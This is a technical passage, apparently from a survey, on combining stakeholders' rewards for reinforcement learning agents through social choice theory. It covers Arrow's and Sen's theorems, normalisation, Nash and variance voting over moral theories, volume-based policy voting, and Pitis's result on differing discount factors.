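First, a group that can impose x over y against everyone else's opposition is decisive about every pair. Suppose its members rank x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. Society prefers x to y because the group imposes it, and y to z because everyone agrees, so it must prefer x to z. We assumed nothing about how the others rank x against z, so by independence society prefers x to z whenever the group does. Similar arguments cover the remaining pairs.

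Second, any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Split it into two parts and give everyone the rankings from Condorcet's cycle:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| First part | x, y, z |
| Second part | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

Both parts prefer y to z, so society does too. If society prefers x to z, it agrees with the first part against everyone else, so by the first step the first part is decisive. If not, society ranks z at least as high as x, so it prefers y to x. Only the second part prefers y to x, so the second part is decisive. We can keep splitting the decisive part until one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

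### Does a decision process escape?

Arrow's first condition requires an aggregation rule to handle every combination of rankings, which is more than a decision process needs. A stakeholder's expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so someone who prefers policy x to policy y must rank an even mixture of the two policies' measures between them. Nobody can rank the mixture above both policies, so some combinations of rankings never occur.

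This does not avoid the theorem, because the proof needs only three options that people might rank in any order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A single state with three actions provides them, since a reward function can assign any three numbers to the actions. Each stakeholder could therefore rank the three corresponding policies in any of the 13 possible ways, counting ties. The same holds for any three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on a single line.

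Restricting the rewards can prevent cycles in majority voting. Suppose all the stakeholders care about the same two values, say helpfulness and safety, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. If the agent may randomise, we can line up the Pareto-optimal policies from the most helpful to the safest. Each stakeholder has a favourite point on the line and likes policies less the further they are from it in either direction, so their preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. Preferences in the running example are single-peaked along the line A, B, C, so the votes produced no cycle.

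The guarantee no longer holds with three values. Suppose three policies score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on three values, and each of three stakeholders cares only about a different one of those values. Majorities then prefer the first policy to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first.

The domain condition faces another objection when the entries of the reward vector are values. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank given options in only one way. A rule for combining criteria would then not have to work for rankings that the criteria could never produce. A developer who already knows every stakeholder's reward could argue similarly that only one set of rankings matters.

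Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem in 1976 for a single set of rankings. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires society to rank x and y the same way as z and w if people divide over both pairs in exactly the same way. Neutrality is easy to reject because it forbids treating a transfer from rich to poor differently from a transfer from poor to rich when the same people support and oppose each. But a developer who rejects it needs information the rankings do not contain.

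### Why cardinal utilities are not enough

Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes we know only how each person ranks the options. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that also knowing how much each person prefers one option to another does not help unless we can compare those amounts between people. The impossibility remains if cardinal utilities replace the rankings but each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

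Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short algebraic explanation. Independence now means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. Suppose a person's utilities for them are $u$ and $v$, and we want to replace these with any other two numbers $u'$ and $v'$ in the same order. We can always do it by changing the unit and the zero:

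$$a = \frac{v' - u'}{v - u}, \qquad b = u' - a\,u$$

Setting $a = 100$ and $b = -200$ changes stakeholder 3's utilities from 2 for A and 11 for C to 0 and 900. Since this change must not affect the group's ranking, the only usable information is that stakeholder 3 prefers C to A. This is again just a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that cardinal utility lets us compare the sizes of one person's gains, but this requires at least three options, and independence allows us to look at only two.

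### Which comparisons allow which rules

Sen described what we can compare by listing the changes to people's utilities that must make no difference to the result. In the next table, $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $a$ and $a_i$ are any positive numbers, and $b$ and $b_i$ are any numbers. A subscript on $a$ or $b$ means that its value may differ from person to person. The rules must satisfy independence and the weak Pareto condition, and the last two rows also require positive utilities.

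| What we can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules allowed, besides dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rankings only) | a different increasing function for each person | none |
| Nothing (cardinal utilities) | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | none |
| Gains and losses (common unit) | $a\,u_i + b_i$ | sum, weighted or unweighted |
| Levels | the same increasing function for everyone | minimum, maximum or another fixed position, such as the median |
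| Gains and levels | $a\,u_i + b$ | sum, minimum, generalised Gini and others |
| Proportional changes (shared zero, free units) | $a_i u_i$ | product, weighted or unweighted |
| Ratios of levels | $a\,u_i$ | every $p$-mean and others |

The earlier results follow from the table. Multiplying stakeholder 3's rewards by ten changes only $a_3$, which leaves the product's ranking unchanged. Adding 100 changes only $b_3$, which leaves the sum's ranking unchanged. Either change can alter the minimum's ranking.

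Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if people's utilities share a common unit but we can compare nothing else about them, the only rules left are weighted sums. If the rule must also treat people alike, it has to be the plain sum. Unlike Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities, this one does not rely on gambles. But it excludes fairer rules only by assuming that we cannot tell who is worse off. Roberts showed in 1980 that if we can compare only levels of utility, a rule that treats people alike must judge each option by whoever occupies one fixed position, such as the worst-off. Choosing the minimum over the maximum requires the further premise that worse-off people count for at least as much as better-off ones.

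A rule that compares both gains and levels still cannot give proportionately more weight to inequality as it grows. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks (8, 14) equal to (10, 10). It must also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) equal to (10, 10), because we can halve or double everyone's distance from 10 by changing the common unit and zero. A generalised Gini function with weights of two thirds and one third is one such rule.

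The product needs no common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. Moving from B to A cuts stakeholder 3's total by 80 per cent and raises each of the others' by 50 per cent, whatever units they use, so the product falls to $1.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$ of its value at B. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, uses the product to correct the common view that we can avoid Arrow's result only by adding comparability or giving up independence. A developer might set each person's zero at what that person would get if nobody deployed the agent. However, behaviour does not reveal this zero, and the last row of the rescaling table shows that the choice of zero can change the outcome.

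A common unit may also be harder to obtain than the table suggests. Suppose we know whose gain or loss is larger but not by how much. In a move from A to C, stakeholder 3 gains 9 points and the other two lose 7 each. If we know only that the gain is larger than either loss, we cannot tell whether it is larger than both together. Roberts proves that if the group's ranking of two options may depend only on the order of people's gains and losses between them, the only non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the Pareto condition adds up two people's utilities and ignores everyone else. Comparisons with other options can show the relative sizes of the gains and losses, but then those options affect how the group ranks the original two.

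### Normalising each person's range

A common suggestion is to give everyone the same scale by setting each person's worst policy to 0 and best policy to 1:

$$\tilde V_i^{\pi} = \frac{V_i^{\pi} - \min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}{\max_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_i^{\pi'}}$$

Adding up these scores is called relative utilitarianism. None of the rescalings in this section change its result, because any change of unit or zero cancels out. In the running example, it selects A.

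Now add a fourth policy, D, worth (−82, −82, 2). Nobody would choose D, because A dominates it. The normalised scores are:

| Policy | Stakeholders 1 and 2 (each), without D | Stakeholder 3, without D | Sum, without D | Stakeholders 1 and 2 (each), with D | Stakeholder 3, with D | Sum, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 2.77 |
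| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 2.86 |
| D | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C now wins because D widens the first two stakeholders' ranges from 7 points to 100 but leaves stakeholder 3's range unchanged. The 7 points the first two lose by moving from A to C therefore count for little.

This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. Ecoffet and Lehman state that condition in terms of adding an action, which fits the example. Normalisation also fails Arrow's version, which keeps the options fixed and changes people's preferences. Suppose D is available throughout and is worth (10, 10, 2) instead. Everyone still ranks the four policies in the same order, and the values of A, B and C are unchanged, but A now wins.

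In a decision process, the lowest score comes from the worst policy the agent could follow. One disastrous action in one state, even if the agent would never take it, can therefore reduce a stakeholder's influence over everything else. Measuring ranges over only the Pareto-optimal policies would exclude D but not a policy worth (−82, −82, 12), which also makes C win despite coming last. Other ways of rescaling, such as dividing by the variance or using ranks, can also make scores depend on which options are available.

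Defenders of normalisation can reject independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's argument that some supposedly irrelevant options are relevant. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence required the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. What people think of a third option may well show how strongly they feel about the other two. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, presents a weaker condition that lets the ranking of two options also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition.

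This defence works better for an option that shows how strongly people feel than for D, which mostly shows how badly the system could fail. In either case, normalisation still compares people, because it treats the distance between each person's best and worst policies as equally important, even if one person stands to lose a home and another a few minutes. Baccelli argues more generally that giving up independence is a way of allowing comparisons between people. A developer could restore independence by fixing a best and worst reference point for each person in advance, but would then have to justify treating those points as comparable across people.

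### Can the comparison be justified?

The economist Lionel Robbins denied that such comparisons had any scientific basis, writing in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Arrow shared this view when he published his theorem. Rejecting comparisons does not give developers a neutral default, because it leaves no grounds for adding up rewards with equal weights, and the Pareto condition alone does not determine a choice between A, B and C.

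Sen replies in *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) that we make some of these comparisons without difficulty. Few people doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen had developed a position between full comparability and none. We specify a range of acceptable exchange rates between different people's units of welfare, and rank one option above another only if its total welfare is higher at every rate in the range.

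Suppose stakeholders 1 and 2 share a unit, and a point for stakeholder 3 is worth $k$ of theirs. This $k$ works like the ratio of weights in a weighted sum, so A wins when $k$ is below 1.5, B wins between 1.5 and 2, and C wins above 2. If we are confident only that $k$ is between 0.5 and 1.8, we can rule out C, because B beats it throughout that range, but we cannot choose between A and B. If we can narrow the range to 0.5 to 1.4, A wins. With no limits on $k$, we cannot rule out any of the three.

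We might instead estimate the missing information and maximise the expected sum. Roberts interprets the Borda count this way. If we know only people's rankings, and have no reason to think that any step between neighbouring options is larger than another, the best guess is that all the steps are equal. But when we estimate an exchange rate, the winner can depend on the unit we use. Suppose $k$ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4. Its average is 2.125, so C wins. If we measure in stakeholder 3's unit instead, a point for either of the others is worth 4 or 0.25, which also averages 2.125, but now A wins, so someone still has to decide which unit to hold fixed.

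This decision is easier to defend if the entries measure something other than satisfaction. Sen argues that satisfaction can be a poor guide because people who have long been deprived may learn to want little. The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing resources that are useful to anyone, and Sen proposed comparing what people are able to do and be. Water and waiting time can already be measured in the same units for everyone, in litres and hours, although a litre is worth more to some people than to others.

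The developer could instead set the exchange rate openly, as a moral choice. This is more honest than accepting whatever units the training process produces, but it gives the developer authority over a question the stakeholders may disagree on. Sen notes that if comparisons between people are matters of opinion, combining those opinions looks like another social choice problem. Partial comparability at least shows how much agreement is needed. To choose A by the sum, the stakeholders only need to agree that $k$ is below 1.5, not on its exact value.

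## Voting on actions and on whole policies

Voting avoids having to set an exchange rate between people's rewards. But an election takes place once, while a reinforcement learning agent may act thousands of times, so its developer can hold a vote on every action or a single vote on the whole policy. Researchers have tried both.

### Moral theories with a budget of votes

In Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, moral theories vote on the action at every step. The theories are utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and deontology, which here counts only harm that the agent itself causes. Each has its own reward function and a credence, which is the developer's degree of belief in it. The credences add up to 1.

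If the theories' rewards shared a scale, the agent could maximise their credence-weighted sum. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) objects that a theory with very little credence could then determine the agent's choice by rating some option as extremely good or bad. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that no shared scale exists. They want each theory to have "proportional say", so that its influence depends on its credence and not on the units of its rewards.

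The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget at the start of an episode. At each step, the theory casts a positive or negative vote on every available action, and the sizes of the votes come out of its budget. The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each theory has its own neural network, which casts its votes and learns, by competing with the other networks, to win the most reward for the theory. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

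The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence instead of scaling its budget, because scaled budgets can give a theory more influence when it is split in two. Suppose a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size, and the agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology. With scaled budgets, utilitarianism can cast a vote of 0.77 and deontology 0.63. If philosophers then split deontology into two versions with 20 per cent credence each, each version can cast a vote of 0.45. Their combined vote of 0.89 beats utilitarianism's 0.77, although nobody has changed their mind about the case.

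Ecoffet and Lehman tested their agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a standard thought experiment in ethics. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X varies from 1 to 10, and the agent can intervene. The rewards are:

| Problem | Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
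| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| Doomsday | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting followed whichever theory had the higher credence, however many people were on the track. There was only one decision to influence, so neither voter had any reason to save part of its budget. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the voters did not know how many people the second would involve, they saved votes if the first had low stakes, and the results became partly sensitive to the number of people on the track.

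When X is large in the double problem, the obvious compromise is to divert the trolley towards two people. Nash voting never chose it, apart from small artefacts near the boundary between the other two actions. A voter with slightly more credence could always outbid its rival, so it had no need to compromise. The agent did sometimes compromise when the voters had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

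### Dividing by the spread

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, variance voting, removes the opportunity for tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its action values. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the future reward that theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its actual compromise policy. The theory's vote for action $a$ is

$$v_i(a) = \big(Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)\big) \,/\, \sigma_i$$

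where $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of its values over the actions in that state. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much its values differ between actions, averaged over the states that the agent visits. (A tiny constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.) The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, $C_i$, and takes the action with the highest total.

Averaging over states makes the method sensitive to stakes. If the agent divided by the spread in the current state alone, a choice between two actions would always produce votes of 1 and −1, and the theory with more credence would always win. Suppose the classic problem is a single choice, with X, the number of people on the track, spread evenly between 1 and 10. The square root of the average variance is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The agent then needs 84 per cent credence in utilitarianism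 to divert the trolley when two people are on the track, but only 37 per cent when there are ten.

In the grid worlds, variance voting responded to X in this way, and it chose the compromise in the double problem when the two credences were similar. Its weakness appeared in the doomsday problem, where adding a disaster that neither theory ever favours changed the agent's choice in many cases from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. In the simplified calculation, the disaster raises utilitarianism's spread from 2.6 to 140 and deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5. The credence in utilitarianism required for the agent to save ten people therefore rises from 37 to 78 per cent.

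Range normalisation has the same fault, as the dominated policy D showed. Nash voting's choices did not change when the disaster was available. The agent could delete dominated actions before calculating the spreads, but that would stop working if it gave even very low credence to a third theory that favoured the disaster.

Once the variances settle, variance voting is a weighted sum with constant weights $C_i/\sigma_i$. It therefore never chooses an action when another is at least as good for every theory and better for one. Like any weighted sum, it also never chooses (4, 4) when (10, 0) and (0, 10) are available, whatever the credences.

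That may be a poor match for what people mean by a compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people to pick the best compromise between three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) or (51, 51, 51) dollars. The second has the largest sum and would also win under variance voting, but the third has the largest product. When different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, participants strongly preferred the one with the largest product.

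### Problems with voting one step at a time

A fourth grid world shows how separate votes can add up to a plan that no theory recommends. The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under deontology, the lie is mildly wrong and the push is seriously wrong, while under utilitarianism the lie is useful only if the push follows. Agents that learned each theory's values by ordinary Q-learning often lied and then did not push. Q-learning had calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if the agent would push next, but deontology won the next vote. Ecoffet and Lehman mostly eliminated this problem by learning the values from the action that the agent actually takes next.

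Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy, because the variances depend on which states the agent visits and those visits depend on the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example with two equally credible theories, where each choice produces variances that favour the other choice, so the agent switches back and forth forever. A randomised policy would be stable in this example, and they outline an algorithm that might find it.

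Their experiments illustrate these failures but don't measure how common they are. They trained each agent only once. Several Nash voting runs never settled, so for those they published the result that looked closest to an equilibrium. They also fixed the credences in advance, whereas *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets features of the situation lower the credence in some theories, which raises the credence in others because credences must sum to 1.

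Choosing a theory at random at each step would be worse. If a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours a catastrophe, it has a 63 per cent chance of being drawn at least once in a thousand steps. A single draw at the start would keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that anyone could limit the world to one draw, since many teams will deploy agents and every update to the credences would require a new draw.

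### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues hold a single vote on the whole policy. The voters are stakeholders with different reward functions, and the candidates are all the policies available in a known environment. Listing them is out of the question: an environment with 243 states and 6 actions has about $10^{189}$ deterministic policies. But policies also correspond to points in the occupancy polytope, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. A stakeholder's rank for a policy can therefore be a share of the polytope's volume:

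$$F_i(V_i^{\pi}) = \frac{\text{volume of policies worth at most } V_i^{\pi} \text{ to stakeholder } i}{\text{volume of the whole polytope}}$$

A rank of 0.9 means that the stakeholder prefers the policy to nine tenths of the alternatives. Rescaling the stakeholder's reward doesn't change it.

The running example becomes a triangle if it has one state and three actions, and repeating each action earns the rewards of A, B or C respectively. Stakeholders 1 and 2 rank A at 1, B at 1/7 and C at 0. Stakeholder 3 ranks C at 1, B at 8/9 and A at 0. The 1/7 equals the chance of A that made stakeholder 1 indifferent between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. An ordinary ballot would show only that B comes second. Ranking mixtures as well shows how strongly each stakeholder prefers one policy to another, so using volumes loses only the comparison of these strengths between people.

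Alamdari and colleagues adapt four ideas from social choice to these ranks:

- The Borda count chooses the policy with the largest sum of ranks.
- Under α-approval, stakeholders approve every policy that they rank at α or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Plurality is the case where α is 1.
- The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, lets any x per cent of the stakeholders veto x per cent of the policies. A coalition blocks a policy if its members all prefer a large enough set of alternatives. For a coalition of 60 per cent, that set must fill more than 40 per cent of the volume.
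- Quantile fairness looks at the lowest rank that any stakeholder gives a policy. The max-quantile rule makes this lowest rank as high as possible.

In the running example they lead to these choices:

| Rule | Policy | Reward of stakeholders 1 and 2 (each) | Reward of stakeholder 3 | Ranks (1 and 2; 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A | 18 | 2 | 1; 0 |
| Approval at 0.8, ties broken by total reward | A | 18 | 2 | 1; 0 |
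| Proportional veto core | about 38% A, 62% B | 14.3 | 7.0 | 0.67; 0.34 |
| Max-quantile | about 24% A, 76% B | 13.5 | 8.1 | 0.51; 0.51 |

Borda and approval give stakeholder 3 the worst available policy. The veto core treats stakeholders 1 and 2 as two thirds of the population and stakeholder 3 as one third, and their ranks are roughly in those proportions. The max-quantile rule does not depend on how many people share each set of preferences, so adding another hundred people with stakeholder 1's preferences would not change its result.

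### Guarantees

The proportional veto core always contains a policy if a coalition must exceed its threshold by a small margin to block. To find one, Alamdari and colleagues let the $n$ stakeholders take turns. Each removes their least-preferred remaining policies, up to just under $1/n$ of the original volume. Because rewards are linear in the occupancy measure, each removal is a flat cut through the polytope, and a binary search finds where to make it.

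No coalition can block a policy that survives. If every member of a coalition prefers some set of alternatives to the surviving policy, none of them can have struck out anything in that set, because they would have struck out the surviving policy first. The set therefore contains nothing the coalition struck out, so it is too small to justify blocking.

Under quantile fairness, every environment also has a policy that all stakeholders rank at $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) or higher, however many stakeholders there are. This policy is the polytope's centre of gravity. By a 1960 theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. The policies that a stakeholder considers worse than this one lie on one side of such a cut, so they make up at least $1/e$ of the polytope's volume.

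The floor cannot be raised in general. If there are as many stakeholders as actions and each stakeholder wants a different action, no policy can beat the floor by more than a margin that shrinks to zero as the number of actions grows. But the centre of gravity does not depend on anyone's preferences, and much better policies often exist. The max-quantile rule searches for them by trying different ranks $q$, using linear programming to check whether any policy gives every stakeholder at least rank $q$.

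### Hard cases and integer programs

The voting rules can be much harder to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove this for plurality, where a stakeholder votes only for policies that are perfect for them, by translating a known hard problem about networks:

1. Each point in a network becomes a stakeholder, and each link becomes a state.
2. In that state the agent chooses one of the two stakeholders at the ends of the link, who receives a reward of 1.
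3. A policy is perfect for a stakeholder only if it chooses that stakeholder at every link they belong to, so it cannot be perfect for two linked stakeholders.

The maximum number of plurality votes therefore equals the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. Finding that set is NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the maximum number of votes.

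Finding the policy that wins an approval vote is NP-hard for any approval threshold above 7/8. It is easy for thresholds up to $1/e$, given a way to measure volumes, because everyone then approves of the policy at the centre of gravity. Whether finding the Borda winner is NP-hard is an open question, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that it is. They show that the max-quantile policy gets at least about 37 per cent of the highest possible Borda score.

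To compute approval in practice, they use an integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. With each stakeholder's reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

$$\max \sum_i a_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i\,F_i^{-1}(\alpha) \le V_i^{\pi}, \qquad a_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where $\pi$ may be any policy in the polytope and $F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the reward that stakeholder $i$ needs in order to approve. Setting $a_i$ to 1 counts an approval and requires the policy to earn it. Setting it to 0 removes the requirement. The program for Borda works similarly but gives each stakeholder a separate variable for each of several reward levels. These programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but commercial solvers often handle them well.

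### A test with five warehouses

The experiments simulate an inspector who can visit at most one of five warehouses at each step. An unvisited warehouse may go from normal to risky and then have an incident. One scenario has five stakeholders who each care about a different warehouse, and the other has ten who each care about a random subset. A random factor for each stakeholder scales the penalties for incidents.

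Alamdari and colleagues drew half a million random policies to estimate the ranks, then averaged the results over ten versions of each scenario. They compared the rules with a utilitarian approach, which maximises the sum of rewards, and an egalitarian one, which maximises the smallest reward. Better results have a lower Gini index, which measures inequality, and a higher Nash welfare.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 5 stakeholders | Gini index, 10 stakeholders | Nash welfare, 10 stakeholders |
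|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval at 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both scenarios, with Borda close behind. Plurality, which is not in the table, served one stakeholder perfectly and ignored almost everyone else. Every rule ran in under ten minutes once the ranks had been computed.

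The comparison with welfare maximisation doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from voting and how much from putting every stakeholder's rewards on the same range. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the randomly scaled rewards, but both measures in the table use rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each stakeholder. A fairer test would have rescaled the rewards before maximising their sum, minimum or product. The results do confirm that adding up learned rewards with arbitrary units can work very badly.

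### Duplicate actions

The volume of a set of policies depends on how the developer describes the environment, so it is not a neutral way to count them. Suppose the agent in the running example has a second button that does the same thing as C. Nothing new is achievable, but the polytope gains a dimension, and more of its volume consists of policies that mostly do C. The max-quantile policy now takes A 13 per cent of the time instead of 24. The first two stakeholders' rewards fall from 13.5 to 12.8, and stakeholder 3's rises from 8.1 to 9.0. Borda is less sensitive to duplicates in this example. It still selects A with 19 identical C buttons, but selects B with 20.

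Actions in a simulator are often chosen for convenience, so this objection is serious. One repair would be to measure volume among the achievable value vectors, which duplicate buttons don't change. Rescaling a stakeholder's reward would still make no difference, because it would stretch every volume by the same factor. But one stakeholder's ranks would then depend on who else was included, since each new person adds an entry to the vectors. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a different repair for a similar problem in RLHF, where near-duplicate answers distort the reward model. They give an answer less weight if it resembles many others.

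In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) replace volume with a probability distribution that the developer chooses openly. Their alternatives are written statements, and a coalition's veto power depends on how likely the distribution is to produce statements its members prefer. They argue that how often a statement recurs can be informative. For example, if a language model writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority, even a small minority can veto the insult because it is rare.

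The distribution must then be acceptable to everyone, because it can determine the winner. If voters split evenly between two statements, the veto core can contain only the one the distribution makes more likely.

This version also replaces volume calculations with sampling. The algorithm collects a sample of statements, then repeatedly picks a random voter and deletes that voter's least favourite, until one is left. The number of samples depends on the required accuracy but not on the size of the population. Chooi and colleagues tested a related veto rule on statements about six political topics, with a language model simulating 100 voters. Each rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the 100 statements. They measured how much extra margin would be needed to stop every coalition from blocking the winner. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for the veto rule, 0.0075 for Borda and 0.0865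 for plurality, which did worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609).

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core from one winner to a committee, which might suit a developer who can deploy several policies at once.

### The cost of ignoring intensity

Ignoring the size of one person's rewards relative to another's helps when the sizes are arbitrary, as they are when a developer infers rewards from behaviour. When the sizes are meaningful, ignoring them discards useful information, as ordinary ballots also do. Borda would select A no matter how much stakeholder 3 stood to lose.

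Ranks can also exaggerate how well a policy serves someone. Suppose one state has a hundred actions and a stakeholder benefits from only one of them. A policy that takes this action 5 per cent of the time earns a twentieth of the best possible reward, but the stakeholder ranks it above 99.4 per cent of policies, because most of the policy space consists of policies that spread their choices widely. Further improvements can hardly raise the rank. This may help explain why Borda was so even-handed in the warehouses, because once a stakeholder's rank is near the top, the sum of ranks rises faster if the agent helps somebody else. In a large environment, a policy in everyone's top 1 per cent may still give them little of the reward they could have had.

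Chooi and colleagues suggest bringing intensity back by making each alternative's probability proportional to its total utility. Vetoing a popular alternative then takes a larger coalition. But they first scale each voter's utilities to add up to 1, which is another form of normalisation and needs the same justification.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use cardinal utilities without requiring a common unit. They treat writing a statement as a decision process in which each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). A person's utility for a finished statement is the probability that a language model representing that person would write it. Their method finds the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product of people's expected utilities, then converts it into a probability for each next token.

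The lottery also guarantees every group that, for example, if it has a third of the people, it could not use a third of the probability to make one member better off without making another member worse off. The difficulty is that the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. Blair and Larson demonstrated the guarantee on a tree with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which has only 81 complete statements.

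## Stakeholders who discount the future differently or hold different beliefs

The methods described so far use one discount factor for all the stakeholders and one model of how the environment responds to the agent. But some people care more than others about what happens in ten years, and some expect a plan to work that others expect to fail. When stakeholders differ in either way, a single Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, may not be able to represent the group's aims, even if each member's aims can be represented by such a reward.

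### The Procrastinator's Peril

Pitis gives an example with one person and two objectives. Every day the person either plays or works. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two objectives gives each plan a total:

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
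| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3, so someone who makes a new plan each day keeps putting off work and always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

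No ordinary reward makes "play once, then work" the only best plan. An ordinary reward always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. The example has a single state, so this policy does the same thing every day.

The problem can arise even when two people receive identical rewards, as Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show with a hotel. Its owners, Alice and Bob, each earn $3 million a year from it. If they expand, each pays $1 million that year instead of earning anything, and then earns $6 million every year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. In millions of dollars, their discounted totals are:

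| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Waiting two years gives the largest sum. An agent that started afresh each year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand. An agent without memory could get about 13.67, slightly more than 13.50, by expanding with a one-in-four chance each year.

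### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that this conflict is general. The theorem has four conditions:

1. **Expected utility:** every member's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. **Dynamic consistency:** if someone prefers one plan for tomorrow to another today, they still prefer it tomorrow. This applies to the group as well as its members.
3. **Pareto indifference:** the group is indifferent whenever every member is, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
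4. **Unrestricted domain and sensitivity:** the rule works whatever the members' preferences are, including their discount factors, and every member can influence the result.

No rule satisfies all four if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

The proof expresses the group's value for a plan in two ways. The first two conditions imply that each member's value for a plan is an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan. The same is true of the group, with discount factor $\gamma_G$. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the group's value is also a weighted sum of the members' values, with the same weights at every step.

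Now suppose the agent takes some action and can then continue in either of two ways. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the differences in value between these continuations for two members, measured at the next step. The immediate rewards cancel because the action is the same. We can discount each member's difference and then add them up, or add them up and then apply the group's discount factor, so

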